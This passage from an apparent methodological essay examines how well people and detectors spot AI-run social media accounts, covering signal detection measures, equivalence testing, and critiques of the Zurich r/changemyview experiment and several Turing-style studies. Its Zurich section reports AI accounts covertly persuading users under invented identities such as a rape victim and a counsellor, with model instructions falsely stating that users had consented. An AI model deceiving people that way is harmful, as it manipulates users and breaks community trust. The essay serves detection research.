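But that comparison mixes two pools of accounts. La Gatta and colleagues say they assessed people on all 305 accounts, but the 58.4% accuracy they report fits only a pool of 166, made up of the 80 bots and the 86 active humans. Bots make up almost half of that pool, so flagging every account as a bot scores 2 × 80 / (166 + 80), or 0.65. The table shows both baselines with the main results.

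| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all 305 accounts | 0.262 | 1.000 | 0.416 |
| Flag the 80 bots and 86 active humans | 0.482 | 1.000 | 0.650 |
| People, any report counts | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.549 |
| People, reports weighted by skill | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
| Highest-scoring detector without retraining | 0.513 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Best single detector after retraining | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 |
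| Retrained detectors combined | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
| Retrained detectors combined with people | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

On the smaller pool, the participants had a lower F1 score than a rule that flags everyone, although they showed some ability to tell bots from humans. Together they reported 53% of the bots and only 36% of the active humans. After the researchers gave more weight to reports from better judges, the shares were 51% and 23%. Their F1 was still low because it falls with every missed bot, and they never reported many of the bots. The highest-scoring detector without retraining called every account a bot, as La Gatta and colleagues point out, so its F1 of 0.678 reflects only the mix of accounts. A study that reports F1 should therefore also give the score for flagging everyone, and the hit and false-alarm rates.

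Accounts reported several times were more likely to be bots than accounts reported once. Of the 30 accounts reported once, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of the 19 reported twice and six of the seven reported four times. Nobody reported 228 of the 305 accounts, and 38 of those 228 were bots. User reports can help a moderator decide which accounts to check first, but an account with no reports may still be a bot.

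#### Subgroups and combined methods

Scores differed widely between some groups of participants. Native English speakers scored 0.516 and non-native speakers 0.153. Participants aged 35 or over scored 0.570 and younger ones 0.344. Men and women scored about the same, and neither Twitter nor Reddit users differed significantly from non-users. The largest gap was in education. Participants with at most a bachelor's degree scored 0.542, and those with a master's or higher scored 0.068. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that highly educated people may have looked for stereotypical signs of a bot that these bots had learned to avoid.

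This evidence is too weak to justify choosing a platform's moderators by their level of education. Only 14 people were in the less educated group, so two or three diligent reporters could account for its score. The scores also can't be averages over individuals, because any split of the 86 participants would then give the same overall average, whereas the split by gender gives 0.45 and the split by education gives 0.15. The researchers may have pooled reports instead, in which case a group's score would depend on how many accounts its most active members reported.

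People who directed more of their likes and follows at bots were better at detecting them. La Gatta and colleagues conclude that active engagement teaches people what bots are like. It may instead be that people who follow many bots see more of them and so have more chances to report one. The effect of being liked or followed by bots is unclear, because the researchers report an effect for likes but not follows in their text, and the reverse in their appendix table.

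Combining people and programs produced a small gain. The detectors were first trained on older collections of accounts, and La Gatta and colleagues retrained them on part of the DartPost data before combining them. A weighted combination of detectors found 54 bots and raised 11 false alarms. Adding human reports reduced the false alarms to eight, with the same 54 bots found. The researchers also report an F1 score of 0.801 for a more elaborate voting method, but with a precision of 0.741 and a recall of 0.746. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

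The weights for human reports are also limited because the researchers calculated each person's skill from the same accounts on which they then tested the method. They compare this to a platform that periodically audits its reporters, which is reasonable, but a platform would have to use the results of a past audit on new bots. There is still good reason to expect some benefit from combining people and programs, because they agreed on only about half of the accounts, little more than chance, and therefore caught different bots.

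### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich planted AI-run accounts on r/changemyview without its members' consent. On this Reddit forum of almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The researchers, who have remained anonymous, described their work in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

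The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, a language model received only the post. In the second, it also received guesses about the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the writer's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply. For every post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winning reply for harmful content before it appeared.

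Users therefore saw selected comments rather than typical output. The reviewers were looking for harm, but they could also have stopped a reply with an obvious blunder.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. In the draft, replies with personal information earned deltas 18% of the time, replies without it 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. These rates are higher than 137 in 1,783, which is about 8%, partly because the researchers left out every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on in the period they analysed. A delta shows that a reply persuaded someone, but not whether that person thought a human had written it.

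### Did users suspect anything?

The draft's only evidence about passing as human is the researchers' statement that users "never raised concerns" about whether a machine had written the planted comments. The researchers believe this confirms that people find AI text hard to recognise, and suggests that networks of AI-run accounts could blend into online communities.

Silence may be weak evidence that nobody suspected an AI, because a reader who thinks a reply is machine-written can ignore it, vote it down or leave the thread without saying why. If 100 readers suspected an AI and each had an independent 1% chance of saying so in public, there would be a 37% chance that all of them stayed silent. Nobody surveyed the people who had received the replies, so nobody knows how many readers were suspicious.

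The forum's rules may also have discouraged accusations. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) preserves the announcement in which the moderators told the community about the experiment. In a note for members wondering how they could comment on "fake AI accounts on the sub without violating Rule 3", the moderators said the rule did not prevent discussion of the accounts named there. Members would not have needed this note if they had normally been free to call one another bots. Those who followed the rules might have kept their suspicions private or sent them to the moderators, and moderators might have removed posted accusations before the researchers saw them.

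The researchers also don't say how they looked for concerns. They don't mention searching the replies for words such as "bot" or "ChatGPT", checking threads that had since disappeared, or asking the moderators about complaints. They described the experiment as still running when they wrote, so the statement can't cover its end. They give no comparison with human commenters. A lack of accusations against the planted accounts would be remarkable if users had accused 2% of ordinary commenters of being AI, but would mean very little if users never accused anybody.

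After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. Jaidka and Ahmed found 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in it, fewer than the 1,783 comments by 34 accounts in the full experiment. Their work helps show what the experiment tested, but they studied only the AI comments, so it can't show whether anyone replied with an accusation.

The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so unless the 250 or so missing comments were mostly follow-ups, the accounts almost never returned to a thread to continue an argument. Users who were suspicious could have questioned an account and received no answer, but they rarely saw one defend itself over several turns. Despite its realistic setting, the experiment was therefore closer to a test of single comments than of conversations.

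The archive also suggests that the comments were recognisable as a group. Half of them were between 200 and 256 words long. Almost all appealed to some authority, with 75% citing an outside source such as a law or a study and 65% citing personal experience. In earlier research on the same forum, most human counter-arguments made no such appeal. Open disagreement appeared in 93% of the AI comments, a much higher share than in human ones. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model code the comments, and their human figures come from other threads, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain. An investigator with all 1,532 comments could have noticed the pattern, which a reader could not have seen in a single comment.

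The choice of forum may have removed some of the clues that readers usually rely on to spot AI accounts. In the side-by-side test of Reddit threads by Bouleimen and colleagues, participants complained that AI comments agreed too readily with other users and lacked personal stories. On r/changemyview, direct replies must challenge the original post, so an AI reply was unlikely to seem too agreeable. Many of the AI comments also told a personal story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that describes being abused at the age of 15 and another that claims to work at a domestic violence shelter. A result from this forum might not hold on one where people mostly agree or exchange short jokes.

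Reddit itself seemed harder to fool than its users. When the moderators made their announcement, they listed 13 of the 34 accounts as still active and wrote that Reddit had already removed the other 21 for breaking its terms of service. They do not explain which terms the accounts had broken, and a spam filter can remove an account without judging who wrote its posts. Still, an operator who loses 21 of 34 accounts has not gone unnoticed, and a study that measures only user complaints would miss these removals.

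Researchers may also not know whether the users their accounts reply to are human. Jaidka and Ahmed report that community members asked how the researchers knew this. If some of those users were bots, their silence is not evidence of whether people were suspicious. A closed platform avoids this problem because the researchers know who holds each account.

### The ethical dispute and what consent allows

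The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and told the community on April 26. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum bans undisclosed AI content, and that they would have refused permission if asked. They were especially troubled by the invented identities, which included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and by the use of people's posting histories to guess personal characteristics.

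The moderators also accused the researchers of changing the experiment after the university's ethics commission had approved it. They said the commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. The University of Melbourne's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* makes the same criticism. The Decoder adds that the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

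The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible, that the people they replied to had asked for opposing arguments, and that a person had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before such studies. However, it judged the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their value.

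Others disagreed about the harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum as a whole, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people. Reviewing individual comments can't prevent that damage, because it arises when the community finds out, even if every comment was harmless. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal action against the university. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

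The researchers' argument that secrecy was necessary is strongest for the conversation itself, because people who know that a reply comes from an AI can't show whether they would have suspected it. But this doesn't explain why the researchers also had to deceive the moderators, or why they had to run the experiment on people who had never joined a study. One of the forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that the moderators are happy to help researchers, especially those who contact them beforehand, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. Secrecy also did little to help the experiment measure suspicion, because the researchers had no plan to ask the people they had deceived what they had thought.

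Participants can consent to a study without knowing every detail in advance. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report recalled the ethicist Sissela Bok's suggestion that, where secrecy is necessary, one can still ask people to accept the type of secret. For planted accounts, researchers would tell recruits that they will join online discussions, that some information about the other accounts will be withheld until the end, and that they can leave at any time. An ethics board can then judge whether the topics and identities are acceptable. The wording should not mention AI. Some participants will still guess, so researchers should ask at the end whether they did.

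A closed platform suits this arrangement because everyone who sees the accounts has agreed to take part. La Gatta and colleagues used DartPost because the major platforms ban bot accounts and covert campaigns. But a research platform is less realistic. Recruits have no reputation to protect there, may not care about the subject, and will never meet the other users again after five days. People who know they are in a study may also be more suspicious than usual, even if nobody mentions bots. Tests with planted accounts on a closed platform therefore probably overestimate ordinary suspicion, but still estimate it much better than tests that announce the accounts.

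After the study, researchers owe participants a debriefing that explains which accounts were AI, why the researchers concealed this, and how to withdraw their data. It should reach each person individually. On Reddit, the moderators' public announcement had to serve as the debriefing, and a user who had argued with a planted account and then left the forum might never have seen it.

Researchers can avoid any new deception by using archives of real discussions. OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, and the subreddit's moderators cited this as a more ethical design. Bouleimen and colleagues also used archived threads. Neither study can show what unsuspecting readers think, because there are either no readers or the readers know they are being tested.

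A researcher could, however, use an archive to check the Zurich statement. With the moderators' help, they could collect the replies to the planted comments, including those that moderators had removed, and the replies to human comments of similar length in the same threads. Two people who did not know which comments were AI-written could then count the replies that voiced a suspicion of AI. This would give an accusation rate for both groups, which is more than the original experiment provides, but it would miss readers who suspected AI and did not say so.

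### Measuring suspicion without prompting it

The following procedure is for a closed platform whose participants have consented to learning some details only afterwards.

1. Assign participants at random to discussions that contain AI-run accounts, accounts run by real people, or both. Keep a record of who runs each account. The human accounts should follow the same rules on topics and posting times, and the people behind them should write without a chatbot.
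2. During the discussions, record suspicion that participants express by themselves, such as asking an account whether it is a bot. A general "report" button with space for a reason is useful, but a button labelled "report a bot" would give the purpose away.
3. Afterwards, begin with an open question that does not mention AI: "What was your impression of this person?" Then ask whether anything about the account seemed unusual. Put the same questions about the human accounts, in random order.
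4. Only then ask directly whether a person or an AI ran each account, with an option for "not sure". Participants must not be able to go back and change their earlier answers.
5. Ask whether they had guessed the purpose of the study, and when. Then debrief them.
6. Have two people code the open answers without knowing which accounts were AI. They should agree beforehand on what counts as suspicion. "He sounded like a robot" might be an insult, while "I wondered if this was ChatGPT" is clearly a suspicion.

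Each participant can give an unprompted answer only once. After the direct question, they are as alert as the judges in an announced test, so their later answers should be grouped with those judges' answers. To track suspicion over several weeks, researchers should therefore question a new group of participants each week and leave the rest undisturbed.

Researchers should report the share of AI accounts and the share of human accounts that aroused suspicion, both before and after the direct question. Suppose that 200 participants each discuss the tram line with one AI-run account and one resident. In the open answers, 8% express suspicion about the AI account and 3% about the resident. Asked directly, 46% call the AI account an AI and 34% say the same of the resident. The direct question has raised suspicion of the AI account by 38 percentage points, but it has also raised suspicion of the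 resident, a real person, by 31.

Because unprompted suspicion is usually rare, such a study needs many participants. Even if none of the 200 had mentioned AI, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If an account's posts reached 10,000 people, that would be up to 150 suspicious readers, any one of whom could alert a moderator.

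## Separating discrimination from a habit of answering "human"

Suppose half the accounts in a test are AI. A judge who calls every account human is right 50% of the time and gives the models a pass rate of 100%. A judge who calls every account AI is also right 50% of the time, but the pass rate is 0%. A judge who tosses a coin gets about 50% on both measures. The pass rates differ widely even though none of these judges can tell AI from human.

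Both measures also mislead when judges have some skill. The example below compares the invented moderator from the two-by-two table with two colleagues who are about equally good at telling the accounts apart but differ in how readily they say "AI". Skill is measured by d′, and the leaning towards one answer by c.

| Moderator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Pass rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
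| Original | 60% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 40% | 20% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Reluctant | 33% | 6% | 67% | 63.5% | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Always answers "human" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 2.58 |

The AI accounts pass 20%, 40% or 67% of the time with equally skilled moderators, depending on how readily the moderators answer "human". A study that happened to recruit moderators who were reluctant to answer "AI" would make the model look much more convincing.

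### From two rates to d′ and c

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell AI accounts from human ones from the judge's tendency to favour one answer. It assumes that each account gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is, and that these impressions form one bell curve for human accounts and another, of the same width, for AI accounts. The judge sets a threshold and answers "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. The measure of ability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The measure of tendency, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold.

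Nobody can observe the impressions, but researchers can work backwards from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

For the original moderator, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842. Their difference, d′, is 1.09. The negative of their average, c, is 0.29, which indicates a mild reluctance to say "AI". Treating "human" as the signal gives the same d′ but reverses the sign of c. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, for example, a negative c means a leaning towards "human".

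The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of AI and human targets. For the judge who always answers "human", with 100 targets of each kind, both rates become 0.5/101, or about 0.005, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of 2.58. The correction hardly matters with that many targets but can largely determine the scores with two or three of each kind. Researchers should apply it to every judge, not only those with extreme rates, so that the scores are comparable.

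The assumption that both curves have the same width may also be wrong, for instance if AI accounts vary less than people do, and d′ then changes somewhat with the threshold. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking judges how confident they are and calculating the AUC, the chance that a random AI target seems more machine-like than a random human one. *Represented but misread* (2026) calculates d′ from the AUC as √2 · z(AUC), which doesn't depend on any single threshold.

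### Ten minutes with undisclosed teammates

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed AI agents in work groups of three without telling the human members. Participants, recruited through Prolific, discussed a task by text for ten minutes: ranking items salvaged after a plane crash in winter, deciding whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or inventing a film plot about artificial general intelligence. Each group had zero, one or two agents, which were either supportive or contrarian.

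The researchers told participants only that they would collaborate with other participants. After the discussion, participants rated each teammate on qualities such as humanness and trustworthiness, then said whether the teammate was human or AI, or that they were not sure. After exclusions, 786 participants had each judged two teammates, for a total of 1,572 judgments.

| Teammate | Judged "AI" | Judged "human" | "Not sure" | Total |
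|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

The hit rate is 217 of 685, or 0.317, and the false-alarm rate is 245 of 887, or 0.276. With the log-linear correction, z(H) is −0.476 and z(F) is −0.593, so d′ is about 0.12. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.007 to 0.257, just includes zero.

The same two numbers give a c of about 0.53, which indicates a clear bias against answering "AI". Judges with the same d′ but no bias would have called 52% of the AI teammates and 48% of the human teammates AI. The participants answered "AI" less than a third of the time for either kind of teammate.

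Yan and colleagues nevertheless call the tendency to answer "human" slight, because they measure it with β. β is the ratio of how often AIs and humans produce an impression exactly at the judge's threshold, and a value of 1 means no bias. It equals exp(d′ × c), which in their study is exp(0.1175 × 0.535) = 1.065. When d′ is close to zero, the two bell curves nearly coincide, so β is close to 1 wherever the threshold lies. Even an extreme c of 2 would have given a β of only 1.26, and the judge who always answers "human" has a β of exactly 1. A study with a small d′ should therefore report c.

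#### Did the agents pass?

Participants judged 52% of the AI teammates human, which has to be compared with the only 56% of real people they judged human. The two rates are close, but there are signs of a small difference. The upper end of the confidence interval for d′ would correspond to picking the AI correctly about 57% of the time in a side-by-side test. Participants also rated the AI teammates lower on humanness, at 5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale (p < .001). Even supportive agents averaged only 5.16, compared with 5.04 for contrarian ones, so a penalty for being disagreeable doesn't fully explain the gap. People may have sensed a difference that was too weak to change many of their verdicts.

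Yan and colleagues also conclude that the average did not conceal a group of skilled detectors, because individual d′ scores clustered around zero. But someone who judged one AI and one human can only get a corrected d′ of −1.35, 0 or 1.35, so a lucky guesser gets the same score as an expert. The researchers also calculated d′ for people whose teammates were all AI or all human, although these people lack either the false-alarm rate or the hit rate that d′ requires. To find good judges, a study has to give each person dozens of targets.

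The conversations contained clues to which teammate was the agent, but participants did not use them. The researchers trained a program on features of each teammate's messages, such as variety of vocabulary, positive tone and the share of function words like "the" and "of". In groups with two people and one agent, the program reached an AUC of 0.983, equivalent to a d′ of about 3.0. It picked out the agent in 95.3% of 149 groups, compared with a third expected from guessing. Leaving out response times did not change the result. The program had an advantage because it learned from labelled teammates in other groups, which participants could not do, and because all the agents followed one of two sets of instructions. Still, the near-zero d′ measures how well these participants identified agents and does not mean that the agents wrote like people.

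### What to do with "not sure"

About 16% of the answers were "not sure", and how they are counted affects c much more than d′. Yan and colleagues write that they excluded these answers from the rates, but 0.317 and 0.276 are shares of all the answers, so "not sure" counts as a failure to say "AI". The table shows the scores calculated in two other ways.

| How "not sure" counts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
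|---|---|---|---|---|
| As not saying "AI" | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Left out | 37.7% | 33.1% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| As suspicion of AI | 47.7% | 44.2% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Participants are nearly unable to tell AI from human in every row, but they look clearly biased in the top row and almost neutral in the bottom one. The agents' pass rate also depends on how "not sure" answers are counted. It is 52% of all answers, 62% if unsure answers are left out, and 68% if they count as passing. The human rate rises too, from 56% to 67% and 72%, so the comparison between AI and human teammates changes little.

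With small samples, the choice of how to score mixed answers can decide the result. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content*, human raters could answer that a text mixed human and AI writing, and they did so for 12 of the 30 texts that people had written alone. They wrongly labeled 13 of the other 18 as AI, a false-alarm rate of 72%. The rate falls to 43% if all 12 mixed answers count as correct and rises to 83% if they all count as wrong.

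A covert account may survive if its readers are merely unsure whether it is human, so deception researchers have a reason to measure uncertainty. If they allow "unsure" as an answer, they should decide how to score it before they see the data, and publish the counts for "human", "AI" and "unsure" so that others can recalculate the results. Alternatively, they can measure uncertainty by requiring a choice between "human" and "AI" and asking for a confidence rating.

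### Being preferred to humans is not being indistinguishable from them

A forced choice removes the habit of answering "human", but the judge may still favour one position on the screen. The criterion in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) measures this kind of preference. Researchers should put the AI on each side equally often.

The judge compares two impressions, and the difference between them has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. This leads to the formula for forced choice:

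d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

In the side-by-side test of Reddit threads by Bouleimen and colleagues, judges were right 61% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.40. An unbiased judge with the same d′ would be right only 58% of the time when judging threads one at a time. The two scores reflect equal skill, so a researcher who compares raw accuracy across the formats will wrongly conclude that people discriminate better when they see threads side by side.

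When GPT-4.5 used a persona, judges in Jones and Bergen's three-party test chose it as the human in 73% of games, so they were correct in 27%. Since z(0.27) is −0.613, d′ is about −0.87. Its magnitude is not far below the original moderator's 1.09, and it is negative because the judges usually mistook the model for the human.

Such a result needs its own name. Researchers who study artificial voices call them "hyperrealistic" when listeners take them for human more often than real voices. A report about text could likewise say that judges preferred the model to the people, and reserve "indistinguishable" for results close to 50%.

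### When "no significant difference" counts as a pass

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. They acknowledge that this treats the failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. The rule also makes it easier to pass in a smaller study. Llama 3.1 with a persona won 49 of 108 games among undergraduates, or 45%, and passed. With the same percentage in 500 games, it would have failed because its win rate would have been significantly below 50%.

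The judges' success in identifying the chatbot ELIZA does not solve this problem, because it shows only that the test could reveal a large difference. The test may still miss a small one.

#### The Finnish Turing test

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail to pass as human in Finland, because models have less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. In their experiment, each judge sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers together, and said after every round which one they thought was human. Judges had to complete at least three rounds before their final verdict and had no time limit, so games took 30 to 100 minutes. The model wrote its own instructions for playing a Finn, and it had to match the length of the human's answers.

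In the 36 completed games, 17 final verdicts were correct and 16 were incorrect. The other three counted as undecided because the judges gave them the lowest confidence rating. The researchers subtracted the incorrect verdicts from the correct ones and divided by the total, which gave (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. This did not differ significantly from zero, so the model met the preregistered criterion for passing.

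Seventeen of 36 is 47%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 63%. Without the undecided verdicts, the share is 52%, with an interval of about 35% to 68%. Both intervals include the 61% that judges achieved on Reddit threads, where they clearly had some ability. If Finnish judges were right 61% of the time, a study of 36 games would find a significant difference from chance only about 30% of the time. The experiment rules out the detection rates above 90% reported for older models, but not a moderate ability to recognise this one.

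The individual rounds also suggest that judges were doing more than guessing. In 23 of the 178 rounds, they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six, because the model usually wrote the more colloquial answer. When they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, they were right more often than wrong. A result near 50% can therefore occur when some clues help judges and others mislead them.

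#### A threshold that is too generous

Another study, *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), set a lax threshold for d′. Two experts judged transcripts of counselling sessions and marked 51% of the human therapists' transcripts as AI, compared with 57% and 60% for two language models. Neither difference was significant, and the paper calls the models' responses "almost indistinguishable" because d′ was below 1. The rates suggest a d′ of only about 0.15 to 0.23, so the description may be fair, but a threshold of 1 is too high to support it. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time with single texts and 76% of the time in a forced choice between two.

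The confidence intervals are also wide. For the model with the larger gap, the odds that an expert would mark one of its transcripts as AI were 1.53 times the odds for a human transcript, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.38. The data are therefore compatible with no difference and with odds more than twice as high.

### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, researchers have to show that any difference is small, instead of assuming there is none until the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each edge of the margin, each with a 5% error rate.

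In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the pass rate of AI teammates was 3.5 percentage points lower than that of human teammates. If all 1,572 judgments were independent, the 90% interval would run from 7.7 points below the human rate to 0.6 points above it. That interval includes zero but extends beyond a five-point equivalence margin, so the study shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence.

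An operator does not mind if an account seems more human than real people, so for covert operations only the lower limit of the margin may matter. A non-inferiority test would then check whether AI accounts pass at most, say, five percentage points less often than humans. GPT-4.5's 73% easily meets that standard but fails an equivalence test, which would require a rate between 45% and 55%.

#### How many judgments are enough

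For a forced choice, the number of judgments needed is approximately

n = (1.64 + 1.28)² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the expected proportion correct, 1.64 comes from the 5% error rate, and 1.28 comes from requiring an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when there is no true difference. With p at 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, n is about 860, whereas the Finnish experiment had 36 games.

If judges see one target at a time, the study has to estimate separate pass rates for AI and for humans, which doubles the variance. It needs about 1,710 judgments of AI targets and as many of human ones, roughly 3,400 in total. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. A small real difference also increases them quickly. If judges are actually right 52% of the time, the forced-choice study needs about 1,700 judgments to show that the rate is within five points of 50%.

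#### Repeated judgments are not independent

These numbers assume independent judgments, which studies rarely have. A suspicious person who judges 20 comments will say "AI" too often, so their twentieth judgment adds less information than a new person's first. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 judgments per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the forced-choice study would need about 1,670 judgments instead of 860, or 84 judges instead of 43.

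The same problem arises when many people judge the same few texts or accounts, as they did with the nine artificial profiles in the imitation Twitter feed. Researchers can account for both problems by using a statistical model that includes differences between judges and between texts, or by resampling whole judges and whole texts when they calculate confidence intervals. Yan and colleagues resampled individual judgments to calculate their interval around d′, although each person had made two.

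Pooling judges' answers can also understate their skill. If the suspicious and the reluctant moderator each judge the same number of accounts, their combined hit rate is 56.5% and their combined false-alarm rate is 23%. This gives a d′ of 0.90, although each moderator's own d′ is about 1.1. When judges differ in how readily they answer "human", researchers should estimate d′ for each judge before averaging, or use a model that allows for different thresholds.

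### What moves the leaning

Instructions can change c a great deal while barely changing d′. In the invented example where a warning raised suspicion of an AI comment from 3% to 55% and of a resident's comment from 2% to 45%, c falls from 1.97 to 0, while d′ rises only from 0.17 to 0.25. The warning mostly made readers more willing to say "AI". *Represented but misread*, which uses language models as judges, deliberately shifts this leaning by reversing the order of the answers or stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts are AI. Neither change should affect the judges' ability to tell AI texts from human ones. Two studies that word the question differently can therefore report different pass rates for the same model.

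How readily a judge should answer "AI" also depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* points out that central banks do not reimburse people for counterfeits, which gives anyone who handles cash a reason to be suspicious. But rejecting too many genuine notes would make cash less useful. Moderators face a similar trade-off. Suppose wrongly banning a person is three times as bad as missing an AI account, so that each false alarm counts three points and each miss one. The suspicious moderator's errors then total 140 points, the original moderator's 100 and the reluctant moderator's 85. The reluctant moderator misses the most AI accounts but makes the best decisions under this weighting. Paid judges in an experiment usually lose nothing by accusing a real person, so we may learn little from their leaning about how moderators behave.

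#### Calling opponents bots

Political disagreement makes people more willing to call an account a bot. Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023), in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, tested this in four studies with 1,986 Americans. In one, 491 people rated tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Liberal tweets averaged 3.69 among Republicans and 3.17 among Democrats, while conservative tweets averaged 4.39 among Democrats and 3.82 among Republicans.

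In another of the studies, 498 people rated eight tweets from the Russian Internet Research Agency and eight from ordinary users. The Russian tweets averaged 4.26 and the others 3.29, so participants noticed some difference. People operated the Russian accounts, although Schweitzer and colleagues treat them as bots, so participants were distinguishing propaganda from ordinary tweets rather than machines from humans. The partisan gap was about the same for both kinds of tweet, which suggests that politics shifted people's threshold without changing how well they could tell the two apart.

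The effect is not always symmetrical. In a study by Schweitzer and colleagues of tweets that disputed election results, Democrats rated pro-Trump tweets as more likely to come from bots than Republicans did (59 against 43 on a scale from 0 to 100), but the parties did not differ significantly over pro-Clinton tweets. *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an experiment with 656 people, found that Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots. *Disagree?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2021) had 151 people judge 24 Twitter accounts and found the expected bias against opposing views in only a subgroup of participants.

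*Duped by Bots* (Kenny et al., 2022) measured the shift on the z scale. Its 113 participants each judged 50 Twitter profiles, half of them probable bots, and leaned strongly towards "human". With each standard deviation of political distance between participant and profile, the leaning moved 0.19 towards "bot". Two detection programs decided which profiles counted as bots, so the study's measure of skill is only as good as those programs. The shift with political distance doesn't depend on them in the same way, because it is based on how often participants said "bot", not how often they were right.

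*Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* notes that people apply the word "bot" to anything from fake profiles and spammers to fully automated accounts, and may use it to dismiss views they dislike. Someone who calls an account a bot may not mean that a language model writes its posts, so a questionnaire should ask who or what wrote them.

If the AI and human accounts in a study differ in their politics, partisan bias can look like skill at detecting AI. Suppose that 100 AI accounts oppose the tram line and 100 residents are evenly split. The judges support the line and cannot recognise AI, but they call 40% of opponents and 20% of supporters AI. Their hit rate is 40% and their false-alarm rate is 30%, which gives a d′ of 0.27, more than twice the value for undisclosed teammates. Judges who oppose the line and have the reverse prejudice would get a d′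 of −0.32. If the researchers compare the AI accounts only with residents who also oppose the line, both values become zero.

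## Allowing for how rare AI-run accounts are

Many tests contain about as many AI items as human ones. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), for example, used 30 articles by people and 30 by language models. An even mix measures the hit rate and false-alarm rate efficiently because neither group is small. But it does not show how often an accusation would be right in a real feed, where AI-run accounts may be rare.

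The moderator in the two-by-two table caught 60% of AI accounts, wrongly accused 20% of people, and was wrong in 20 of 80 "AI" verdicts. Suppose the same moderator judges 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are AI-run. The moderator catches 60 of the 100 AI accounts and accuses 1,980 of the 9,900 people. About 97% of the accusations are now wrong, even though the moderator's skill hasn't changed, because there are 99 times as many people as AI accounts.

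### How often an accusation is right

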